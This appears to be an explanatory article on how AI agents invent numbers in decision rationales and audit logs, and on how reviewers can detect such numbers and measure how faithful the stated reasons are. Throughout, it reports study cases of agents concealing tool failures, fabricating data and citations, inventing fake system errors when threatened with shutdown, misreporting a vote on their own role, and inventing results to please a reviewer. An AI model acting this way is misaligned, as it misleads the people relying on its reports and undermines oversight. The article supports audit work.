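# Fabricated numbers in the decision rationales and audit logs of AI agents

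## What an agent's record contains and when a number in it is fabricated

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. Many agents also write a decision rationale, which explains why they acted and often contains percentages, counts, scores and probabilities. Companies store these rationales in an audit log so that someone can check the agent's work later. A number in a rationale is fabricated if it is presented as a finding but no measurement, source or calculation produced it.

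In *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, Neely (2026) argues that a chat log is enough for an agent that drafts summaries, but that an agent that spends money, commits a business or advises a customer needs more than a chat log. If someone disputes a transaction, the agent's own explanation of it is very weak evidence, however confident it sounds.

### From a request to a log entry

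A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out an agent's actions. In the usual arrangement for Claude models, described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, an application sends the model a task and a list of tools, with the form of input each one takes. The model answers with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The application runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model then either makes another request or writes its final answer. A request and its result together make up a tool call. OpenTelemetry, a project that publishes common formats for software logs, defines an agent in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* as a model that has tools and can also plan and carry out a task on its own, such as completing a financial transaction for a user.

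In a hypothetical example, a manager asks an AI purchasing agent to order a batch of parts from the better of two suppliers, A and B.

1. The model requests supplier B's order history. The database program returns 40 orders, 31 of them on time.
2. The model requests current quotes. The program returns 100 for supplier A and 88 for supplier B.
3. The model settles on supplier B and calls the purchasing tool, which places the order and returns a confirmation.
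4. The model writes its rationale to the log: "Selected supplier B: 93.4% on-time delivery across 1,240 orders, 12% cheaper, risk score 0.18, confidence 94%."

### System-recorded and model-written entries

The surrounding software can log the first three steps without the model. It ran the queries, so it has the time, the tool's name, the arguments and the returned rows. These are system-recorded entries. The sentence in the fourth step is a model-written entry, as is any other summary, observation or reason the model generated. The software may have saved and timestamped that sentence, but it did not check the contents.

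A reviewer can easily miss the difference, because both kinds of entry tend to sit in the same file and format. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a format that records each step of an agent's work as one block of structured data. In their running example, an agent investigates a database outage. One block holds the name of a diagnostic tool, its output (two nodes working, the third with no listener) and its running time of 340 milliseconds. The same block also holds the agent's intent, its observation that the dead listener explains the fault, and its inference about what to do next. All of it looks like instrument output. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent fills in the reasoning fields itself. They do not take its account of the tool calls on trust either, and they describe an agent that reported a search in the region Montreal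 when its request had named Ashburn.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, compares two log entries, constructed for teaching, about emails that an agent sent. Both list the tool, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and the time. One also names a permission from a separate authorization server, which an auditor can look up in the server's own log. Instead of a permission, the other has only a note that a user confirmed the email in the agent's chat window. The entries look equally official, but only the first leads to a record that the agent did not write. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls audits that rest on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence".

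Deployed systems mix the two kinds. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts smartphone reminders and saves a log after every run. The log covers the period of data it examined, how much data was available, the patterns it found, and its decision and reasoning for each reminder. A list of headings like this one does not show whether the software counted the available data or the model described the amount.

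Knowing whether the system or the model wrote an entry isn't enough to tell whether it is true. The software accurately records the arguments of a tool call, but the model wrote those arguments. *System 1 agents* (2026) compares twelve agents and estimates that six of them invented a value in between 5.5% and 17.9% of their calls; the other six invented none. Tool results can also be misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines the code that turns a tool's internal result into the text a model reads. That text can leave out the fact that a list was cut short, or present an estimate as if it came from a record. If the purchasing agent's query program cut the list off at 40 rows without notice, a log entry of "40 orders" would match the tool result but give the wrong number for the supplier.

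Sometimes the entry a reviewer needs is missing. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, logging software records the arguments and results of tool calls only if the operator turns this on, because such content is often sensitive and large. OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* includes a case in which a user asks about the weather in Paris, a tool returns "rainy, 57°F", and the model answers that it is rainy, with temperatures around 57°F. With content capture off, the log keeps the tool's name and an identifier for the call, but not the city or the temperature. If a company kept this default and stored its purchasing agent's rationales elsewhere, it would have the 93.4% on file but no rows to compare it with.

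### The supplier entry, number by number

Suppose the reviewer does have the database. It holds the two quotes and 40 orders from supplier B, but the figure 1,240 appears nowhere in it.

| In the log | In the database | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,240 orders | 40 orders | Invented count |
| 93.4% on time | 31 of 40, or 77.5% | Misreported rate |
| 12% cheaper | Quotes of 88 and 100 | Correct calculation |
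| Risk score 0.18 | No score and no formula | Score that no procedure defines |
| Confidence 94% | Nothing | Probability the model assigned to itself |

The count is the plainest case of fabrication. No query returned 1,240 of anything, and no sum over the returned rows gives it.

The rate is harder to classify. Wherever 93.4% came from, it doesn't match the real rate in the database. It may be fabricated, but it could also be supplier A's rate, or supplier B's rate for one good quarter, which would make it a real number in the wrong place. Such misplaced numbers are common in at least one setting. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled by hand 256 numbers from papers that AI research agents had written. Of the 53 results they found without proper support, 47 were values in the agent's own files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One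 paper gave 1.57 as an overhead multiplier, but the files had 1.57 only as the number of seconds that a step took to run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled the other six results "not found" rather than fabricated, because an agent can compute a value and never save it.

The two wrong numbers in the supplier entry are also consistent with each other, so a reviewer who tests the entry only for internal consistency would pass it. The GRIM test, an older check on published statistics, flags an average that the stated sample size could not have produced. It would flag an on-time rate of 93.4% for 40 orders, because 37 on-time deliveries make 92.5% and 38 make 95%. It does not flag the same rate for 1,240 orders, because 1,158 out of 1,240 rounds to 93.4%.

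The figure "12% cheaper" is correct, since supplier A quoted 100 and supplier B quoted 88. The entry omits both quotes and the fact that the percentage is relative to supplier A's price (relative to supplier B's price, supplier A is 13.6% more expensive). A reviewer who has the two quotes can still check the figure quickly.

The reviewer cannot check the risk score this way. If the company had defined risk as the share of late orders, the score would be 9 out of 40, or 0.225, and the reviewer could mark 0.18 as wrong. Without a definition, there is no correct value to compare with 0.18. The score is still fabricated, because it is presented as a finding but no procedure produced it. No calculation produced the 94% either, but unlike with the risk score, someone could collect many decisions with a stated confidence of 94% and count how many turned out well.

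Agents have both misreported real figures and invented figures with no basis. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent that created four new task files and reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14. The true total was 10. The four files existed, but the wrong count had already gone into a project document, which then needed its own correction. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to ask a colleague for approval to delete some code repositories. When the colleague asked something that the agent's instructions did not cover, the agent answered "1-2 weeks". Nothing in its instructions, its earlier steps or its view of the environment supported that estimate.

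Calling a number fabricated describes where it came from and does not imply that the agent meant to deceive anyone. A language model continues a text with words that fit, and a rate, an order count and a score all fit in a comparison of suppliers, whether or not the model has the data. The process that copied the two quotes correctly can also produce 1,240. Showing deception would require further evidence, such as the agent writing the true count in its private reasoning and a larger one in the log that its manager reads.

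### False precision

False precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence supports, and even a correct number can have this fault. Suppose the purchasing agent had logged "77.5% on-time delivery". That figure is exact as a description of 40 past orders, but a buyer reads it as a guide to how supplier B will deliver in future, and 40 orders allow only a rough estimate of that. One more late delivery among the 40 would have made the figure 75%, and one fewer would have made it 80%.

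The usual rough calculation treats each order as an independent trial with the same chance of arriving on time. The standard error of the rate is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.775 \times 0.225}{40}} \approx 0.066$$

and 1.96 standard errors on either side of 77.5% give a 95% interval from about 65% to 90%. The exact binomial method, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues use for their own small samples, puts it at roughly 62% to 89%. Both are probably too narrow for real deliveries, since one strike or one storm can delay several orders together. Against a range of some 25 percentage points, the decimal in 77.5% conveys nothing. "31 of 40 orders on time" is shorter on apparent exactness and more informative, because the reader can see how small the sample is.

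An invented sample size makes the problem worse. If supplier B had filled 1,240 orders with 93.4% on time, the same formula would give a margin of only about 1.4 points either way. A reader who believes the count therefore has reason to trust the rate to within a point or two, although the real data could not establish any rate that precisely.

### Truth, support and influence

A reviewer can ask whether a number in a rationale is true, whether a source or a calculation supports it, and whether it influenced the decision. People often confuse these questions, and research on agents usually tests only one at a time.

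Whether a number has a source does not determine whether it is true. An agent that skipped the database query and correctly guessed "40 orders" would have logged a true number without support. If a warehouse clerk had entered the wrong delivery dates, "31 of 40" would have a source but be false. A missing source is also weaker evidence against a number than a source that contradicts it. Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that an agent's records contradict from claims that go beyond what the records establish, and they note that a gap in support does not by itself make a claim false.

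For that reason, some audit methods allow a third verdict. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) compares an AI companion's descriptions of itself with its logs and source code, and sorts each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. Zhao uses almost the same verdicts, but calls the third "undecidable". Zhao also requires the auditor to show that a record is complete for the period before rejecting a claim because something is absent from it. In the supplier entry, the quotes support "12% cheaper", and the risk score remains undecidable. The order table contradicts the count of 1,240 only if it holds all of supplier B's orders. If older orders are in an archive that the reviewer cannot open, the count and the rate are undecidable too.

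A true and well-supported number may still have no influence on the decision. Suppose the purchasing agent's instructions listed supplier B as the preferred vendor, and the agent would have chosen it at any price. The 12% would then be a decorative number, accurate and easy to verify but with no effect on the choice. A fabricated number can also influence a decision, as it would if the model produced "1,240 orders" early in its reasoning and then weighed the suppliers on that basis. The log entry would read the same in all these cases, so a test of influence has to change something and see whether the decision changes.

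*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) describes an experiment with populations of language-model agents. Software drew each agent's action at random from the model's probabilities, and the action sometimes contradicted the explanation the model had just written. When other agents would see the explanation, the researchers discarded it and had the model write a new one to fit the action. They did this in 11% of the 92,874 decisions that honest agents made in that condition. Some of the replacement explanations may have been sensible and even true, but the model wrote them after the action was fixed.

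## How often agents invent numbers and what sets it off

Published rates of false or invented results in AI agents' work run from about 4% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from what researchers count, such as single numbers or whole cases, and from how hard they make it for agents to answer honestly. In *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), agents wrote papers with the raw data at hand, and about 4% of the numbers they added were wrong. MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of research agents cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of inspected cases.

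### Counting fabricated numbers

A company can estimate how often its own agents invent numbers by drawing a random sample of log entries and checking each one in four steps.

1. Extract every number from the entry.
2. Trace each number to a tool result or another source that the agent did not write.
3. Recompute every number that should follow from others, such as a percentage or an average.
4. Classify the numbers that remain: the record contradicts them, they belong to a different quantity, nothing produced them, or the evidence does not settle the matter.

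Small choices in these steps can change the rate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues extract only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, because most whole numbers in research papers are counts, indices or years. That rule would skip "1,240 orders", the most obvious fabrication in the supplier entry. Nguyen and Bagci skip only whole numbers below 10.

Searching an agent's files for a matching value isn't enough to trace a number, because the files can hold hundreds of thousands of values and a wrong number often matches one by accident. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 1,351 numbers from agent-written papers and shifted each by seven units in its last decimal place. Nearly nine in ten of the shifted numbers still matched something in the agents' files. A reviewer therefore has to confirm that the matching value describes the same quantity. The agent's own notes also have to be excluded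 from the evidence, since otherwise a number the agent invented in one summary would support the same number in the next. Tool results signed by the tool itself would make those notes easier to exclude.

Recomputation matters because agents calculate many numbers that no file contains. In Nguyen and Bagci's experiment, agents revised papers on 10 research projects and added or changed 1,192 numbers. Two models separately audited a random 300 of these and agreed on 13 errors. A search for stored values caught one of the 13, while a program that reran the agent's calculation caught 12. Team members then recomputed 122 of the numbers by hand and found 16 errors, including two that both models had passed. Most of the errors were small slips. For instance, one agent reported a difference of 48 percentage points when the data showed 48 episodes out of 200, or 24 points. Nguyen and Bagci conclude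 that their agents computed new results and did not invent them.

The error rate also depends on which numbers are counted. The 13 errors are 4% of all 300 numbers, but some of those numbers were not claims about results. The errors are 6% of the 206 numbers that both models classed as either correct or wrong.

The share of entries with a bad number is usually much larger than the share of bad numbers. If each number is wrong with probability $r$, independently of the others, an entry with $k$ numbers contains at least one error with probability

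$$1 - (1 - r)^k$$

If 4% of numbers are wrong, an entry with five numbers has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. The drafts in the Nguyen and Bagci experiment averaged 30 new numbers each, so at that rate 71% of the drafts would contain an error. The share would be lower if the errors clustered in a few drafts. The supplier entry counts as one faulty entry out of one, or as four unsupported numbers out of five.

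A fabrication rate that counts only invented numbers can also miss other invented claims. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which the model Fable 5 produced accurate tables from result files but, in the same tone, made three unsupported claims about how a study was designed. Checking only the tables would have revealed no fabrication. The model admitted inventing the claims when the user challenged it.

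### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Tracing thousands of numbers by hand is expensive, so researchers often have a second language model do the classifying. This judge will miss some fabricated numbers and flag some genuine ones. Its sensitivity is the share of fabricated numbers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of genuine numbers that it passes. The overall share that it flags mixes correct flags with false alarms:

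$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 20% of the numbers in a log. The estimated share of fabricated numbers is 0.10 divided by 0.70, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 numbers, 143 would be fabricated. The judge would catch 114 of those and wrongly flag 86 of the 857 genuine ones, for a total of 200 flags.

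With these error rates, the share of numbers flagged is higher than the share actually fabricated whenever the latter is below a third. An agent that never invented a number would still have 10% of its numbers flagged. A weaker judge can make the flagged share too low. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a set of 211 human-labelled numerical claims, 53 of which (25%) lacked proper support. The model accepted 19 of those 53 and rejected about 8 of the 158 supported claims, so it flagged only about 20% of the set.

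Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimated from a smaller set of hand-labelled numbers. Suppose the judge in the example scored 1,000 numbers, and the company measured its error rates on 100 fabricated and 100 genuine ones. The 95% interval that Lee and colleagues propose would then run from about 5% to 22%. Nearly four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so labelling more genuine numbers would narrow the interval most. The correction also assumes that the hand-labelled numbers are about as hard to judge as those in the log, but a judge that does well on obvious inventions may do much worse on real values in the wrong place.

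### Failed tools and missing data

Agents often conceal a failure when a tool breaks or a file is missing. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that the models could not complete as asked. A judge model, GPT-5, then checked whether the final answer disclosed the problem. (GPT-5 was also one of the 11 models in the test.)

| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
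|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tool for reading files | Did not report the failure | 63% | 28–98% |
| File lacks the answer | Did not report the gap | 76% | 55–90% |
| Unreadable file beside a similarly named one | Used the other file without saying so | 54% | 3–90% |
| No tool for downloading | Did not report the failure | 72% | 30–98% |
| No tool for downloading | Invented the file | 22% | 5–43% |
| File to download does not exist | Did not report the failure | about 60% | 0–83% |
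| File to download does not exist | Invented the file | about 45% | 0–70% |

These are rates of concealed failures and invented files, and many of the tasks did not call for a number. Some of the logs do show an agent concealing a failure by inventing a number. In a task about the drug Xarelto, the agent's search ended with "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The models are also old now. GPT-5 is the only one with zeros in the table, which Guo and colleagues think is probably because it was trained against deception.

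Strict answer formats made agents more likely to conceal failures. Many of the tasks with a broken tool or an unhelpful file required the agent to return only a multiple-choice option or a small data structure. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement, unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% in DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% in Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% in GLM-4.5. Log formats are often strict in a similar way, with required fields for a count, a score or a confidence level. An agent required to fill in a "risk score" may well invent one, although this experiment did not test log fields.

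Guo and colleagues also tried a remedy, telling the same three models not to guess or simulate and to report anything unusual. The share of failures that the models concealed fell from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50% and from 78% to 30%.

Those figures don't show whether the instruction stopped the models from inventing things or only from hiding that they had, because Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if it labelled an invented file as synthetic. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, recorded invention and disclosure separately. They asked seven models for reports based on data files that were empty or far too small. In half of the runs, they also instructed the agent not to stop, ask for clarification or report failure.

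| | With the pressure instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that used synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57%) | 35 of 63 (56%) |
| Runs that did not disclose it | 13 of 63 (21%) | 2 of 63 (3%) |

Pressure to finish changed how often the agents disclosed that their data was synthetic, but hardly changed how often they made data up. The paper's discussion claims that every model invented data in all of these tasks, but its counts contradict this. The runs were labelled by hand because a model judge with a checklist for each task stayed below 85% accuracy.

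One of the undisclosed cases closely resembles the supplier entry. A sensor data file contained nine column headings but no rows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 2,400 rows, a vibration level of 3.50 mm/s, a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and a speed of 1,487 revolutions per minute. It then drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that did not appear in the file.

An invented input can be harder to find than an invented result. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining the results of published trials on weight gain. A web tool returned a message that one source's numbers were in images it could not read. The agent assumed a typical weight gain of about 2,800 grams, reconstructed the trial's averages from descriptive remarks, and ran a standard analysis on them. It reported an effect size of −2.55 with a p-value of 0.047. A reviewer who reran the analysis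 would get the same values, because the invented numbers are in the input table. The paper calls this kind of fabrication rare, and the agent did label the step a "reconstruction" in its code.

*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which covers agents for the Earth sciences, describes a cruder form of fabrication. After a download failed, agents generated random numbers and stored them in variables named like climate-model output. The developers now have a program that halts the work when it finds this pattern in the code.

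Agents also invent numbers when nothing has failed. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent for electricity networks that had a working simulator. When asked how much capacity one connection point could take, the model DeepSeek-R1 answered "approximately 127 MW" without running the simulator. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. In another exchange from *From FAIR to AWARE*, an agent said an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres" from the coast, although the data it received contained no such distance. The answer was roughly right but falsely precise, and a reader could not tell it apart from the figures that did come from data.

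### Gaps and conflicts in the instructions

When a request leaves out a value that a tool requires, an agent may make one up before any tool has run. *System 1 agents* tested this with 174 such requests. The correct response was to choose the right tool and ask the user for the missing value, which no language model did in more than 5.7% of cases. The models mostly either answered without calling a tool or made up the value. The worst model made it up in 62.1% of cases, and the model with the best overall accuracy did so in 27.6%.

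The rate is lower across ordinary requests, at most 19.7% of tool calls for any of the nine language models compared. Each model was tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning did not eliminate the problem. Most of the invented values were settings, file paths and options that the user had never mentioned, so the rate covers more than numbers. It is also slightly too low, because the test accepted any value that appeared in the request, even if the model used it for the wrong purpose. All nine models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

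When an agent invents an argument for a tool call, the invented value also ends up in a system-recorded entry. Suppose a manager asks the purchasing agent for supplier B's recent delivery record without giving a period, and the agent queries the last 90 days. The log then contains a genuine result for a period that the agent chose, not the manager.

Conflicting instructions can lead agents to invent explanations. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) starts with an incident in a deployment test at a bank. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, had to be helpful, stay in character, keep its rules secret and withhold billing data until the customer entered a one-time password. When a user threatened to shut it down, it printed a software error message with a memory address, and then two more. None of these errors had occurred. The agent returned to normal as soon as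 the user offered the password.

Rodríguez and colleagues then reproduced the behaviour with a simulated customer. They added instructions in stages, each removing another honest answer, such as referring the customer elsewhere or admitting to being an AI. While honest answers remained available, the agent invented no system faults in 360 turns. When most or all of those answers were blocked, it invented faults in six of eight longer sessions, in between 1 and 30 of each session's 60 turns. In one session it blamed a delayed transfer from the customer record system to a billing module, although its instructions described only a customer records screen that was still loading. In the most restrictive setting, its instructions included a fragment of an error message, and the agent added a 30-second timeout as if it had observed one.

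Six out of eight can't be read as a rate for deployed agents, because the sessions used a single model and the earlier stages had already allowed it to offer plausible explanations and hinted at excuses it could invent. The experiment does support the narrower point that rules can combine so that no truthful answer complies with all of them. In a log, the invented timeout would look like a measurement. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that correct data restored honest answers only if it arrived early; after several turns of invention, the agent ignored it.

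### Persuasion, placeholders and requests for evidence

Some goals are easier to reach with an impressive number. In AI Village, a public project, language-model agents with their own computers and internet access work on open-ended goals such as reducing poverty. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky reports that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or inventions. To promote a puzzle game, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up engagement figures, and its reasoning contained only the note "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". In another case, human viewers asked for a public vote on whether the model o3 should keep its role as leader. When asked for the result, o3 reported one in its own favour without checking, although nine of the 13 votes were against it.

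These are anecdotes, some of which Tekofsky chose because they are funny, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents invent numbers. The same goals also did not affect every model equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all accurate. The project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each without finding one that stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied.

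False numbers can also come from placeholders. When o3 could not find the data it needed, it sometimes created "synthetic" values and noted in its memory that they were synthetic. An agent's memory is compressed as it grows, and Tekofsky suspects that this removes the warning but keeps the values. The values would then appear as facts in later entries without the agent inventing anything new, and a reviewer would have to check the oldest version of the memory to learn that they were synthetic.

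Criticism from a reviewer, like a goal to persuade, can lead an agent to invent numbers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a writing agent that revised its papers in response to an AI reviewer. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes), the agent often made up the results, and its score improved. Telling the agent not to invent data did not reliably stop this unless it also received enough real results.

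The agents in Nguyen and Bagci's experiment also revised papers under pressure from a reviewer, yet almost all of their new numbers were correct. They had the raw data and could compute what the reviewer asked for. They were also about a year newer, so the difference could come from better access to data, better models, or both. Access to data fits the rest of the evidence, since most of the high rates of invented numbers come from tasks where the agent could not have obtained the true value.

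A request for sources is the best-tested trigger of this kind. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registered hypotheses and methods before asking open-weight models 900 questions on law, science and medicine. The main analysis used 12 versions of these models, saved at different stages of training. Base models have only learned to continue text. Training them further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%.

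Naboulsi then held each model fixed and changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the models with later training and lowered it in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Longer answers do not explain this, because the effect of asking for citations exceeded that of asking for an equally long answer by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the preregistered one. Agents that must support each decision with evidence in an audit log face a similar request. No one has tested whether they respond by inventing numbers as readily as these models invented citations.

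Commercial research products do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited were fabricated. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) examined investment reports from such agents and could not verify 10% to 20% of the claims from the sources they cited. That rate covers dates, names and descriptions as well as figures, and an unverifiable claim may still be true. One report correctly valued a software company's takeover at $35 billion but cited a page that had never existed. The same report dated the end of a British competition inquiry to February 2024, but the government page it linked to gave 3 November.

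### The incentive to guess

The best-known explanation for all this comes from Kalai and colleagues (2025). In Naboulsi's summary, they argue that standard training and testing reward a confident guess over an honest admission of ignorance. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. A guess that has probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and declining to answer earns none, so even a 1% chance of hitting the right order count makes guessing worthwhile. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, the average becomes

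$$p - c(1 - p)$$

The expected score for answering is positive only if $p$, the probability of being right, is greater than $c/(1 + c)$, where $c$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The incentive is stronger if the grader does not check the answer, because an invented number scores as well as a real one. The revised papers in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* gained points this way. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information on whether the cited works existed. It scored the output of models with later training higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

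Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes of fabrication, but Naboulsi points out that their analysis does not separate the two empirically. Naboulsi tried to separate them with questions that had well-known sources, real but obscure sources, or no correct source. If the reward drives fabrication, later training should raise it most where the incentive to invent a source is strongest. Fabrication instead rose on all three kinds of question, with no such difference between them, and the result held after Naboulsi added three more model versions. Naboulsi concludes that the reward may be the cause, but that models simply following the request for citations could explain the data equally well. Deciding between these explanations would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

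Other researchers emphasize different causes. *SciIntegrity-Bench* cites theoretical work arguing that some hallucination is unavoidable in any useful language model, so better scoring could reduce it but not end it. The paper also blames training that rewards completion over refusal. Guo and colleagues point to how agents learn of failures. A message such as "file not found" appears as just another line of text, and the agent may treat it as a minor glitch and carry on. Both ideas are compatible with the incentive to guess, but they suggest different remedies. If weak error signals matter most, a developer could make the software halt the task after a failed tool call, without retraining the model.

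### What the rates measure, and in which agents

Only two studies, Alfaqeeh et al. and Nguyen and Bagci, calculate rates for single numbers, and both studied research papers. The tool-call rates cover values of every type. The other studies count concealed failures, runs with synthetic data, conversations with an invented fault, citations, or claims in general. None of these figures can be converted into a share of invented numbers without more data.

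Failure rates for whole papers are especially easy to misread as fabrication rates. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed a benchmark in which a model judge passed only 21 of 135 agent-written papers on research integrity. Checks for hard-coded values failed only 1% of the time, while checks on whether the paper matched the code failed 52%. In a typical failure, the paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs had 320, or ten repeated runs where the agent had done nine. The pass rate also depends on the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, the original judge passed 6 and a second model passed 12.

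*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a count from live operation. It describes a public run in which an automated research system worked for 417 hours and produced 166 papers, along with the code, logs and raw results. Volunteers with access to those files reviewed 140 papers and flagged integrity problems in 39 (28%). They looked for eight kinds of problem, including fabricated results, false citations, mathematical errors and faulty experimental design. One reviewer's flag was enough for a paper to count, and 47 of the 282 reviews (17%) flagged a problem. Before finishing each paper, the system had compared the paper's numbers with the source files, a check that many company logs never undergo.

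No study cited here samples the audit logs of agents that handle purchases, payments or customers. The bank incident came from a deployment test, and AI Village is a public demonstration. Outsiders would struggle to count invented numbers even in the logs of research agents, whose makers tend to publish more. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 working systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run.

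## Whether the stated number influenced the decision

A reviewer can trace every number in a log entry to its source and still not know why the agent acted. If the purchasing agent chose supplier B only because its instructions named B as the preferred vendor, a manager who reads "12% cheaper" in the log will wrongly expect the agent to switch to supplier A when B raises its prices.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the decision. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) measured it on questions from medical licensing exams. One question asks the model to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice with a blood pressure of 88/55 and a pulse of 55. She is alert and oriented, denies being underweight and refuses meals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always cited her vital signs, but removing them from the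 question had little effect on the model's choice. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect, but the explanations never mentioned it.

### Changing one number and running the agent again

The basic test is to change one number in the agent's input, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent decides differently. To run it on the supplier decision, a company would need the saved tool results and a copy of the purchasing tool that places no real orders.

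1. Run the agent 100 times on the original data and count how often it chooses supplier B.
2. Change supplier B's quote from 88 to 112, which makes it 12% dearer than supplier A instead of 12% cheaper.
3. Run the agent another 100 times and count again.

Suppose the agent chooses supplier B in 88 of the first 100 runs and in 85 of the second 100. Reversing the price advantage cost supplier B only three runs, so the price was close to decorative. The standard error of the difference is

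$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{100} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.048$$

which gives a 95% interval from about −6 to 12 percentage points. A modest effect of price is therefore still possible. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same shares, the margin would shrink to about 3 points either way.

The company needs to repeat the runs because the agent chose supplier A in 12 runs even with the original data. If the company reran the agent only once at the higher price, a choice of supplier A could easily be chance. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating single runs as definitive evidence. Even 1,000 runs only show how the agent tends to act on this data, not what happened in the run that placed the order.

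Matton and colleagues express the effect of a change as a single number. They compare the model's probabilities for each answer $y$ before and after the change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{effect} = \sum_y P_{\text{after}}(y) \, \ln \frac{P_{\text{after}}(y)}{P_{\text{before}}(y)}$$

The result is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more. For the supplier example, it is 0.004. If supplier B had fallen from 88 runs to 40, it would be 0.65. In the cheerleader question, it was 0.07 for the vital signs and 0.32 for the mental status.

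This method measures faithfulness as the correlation between how much each piece of information affects the model's answer and how often the model's explanations cite it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.27 on the cheerleader question, although the 90% interval ran from −0.75 to 0.22. Across 30 medical questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.30, GPT-4o scored 0.34 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.50.

The same kind of test can show why a model produced a wrong number. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code with a function that returned random whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the range as 2 to 9, and its range was wrong in 26 of 30 runs. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which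 suggest the ends of a range. After the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 runs.

In another of their cases, a model instructed to respond with "NO other text" invented a file name for a tool call. Without that instruction, it reported that the file was missing. This fits what Guo and colleagues found about strict answer formats and concealed failures. An investigation by the system costs about $1 to $2, so a company could afford one for a disputed decision, although investigating long agent runs would cost more.

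The figure "1,240 orders" appears nowhere in the input data, so a tester cannot change it there. If the model wrote the figure in its reasoning before placing the order, the tester can edit the reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether the order changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a related test that cuts off the reasoning after each sentence and asks for an answer. If the answer stops changing early on, the model probably wrote the rest of the reasoning after reaching its conclusion.

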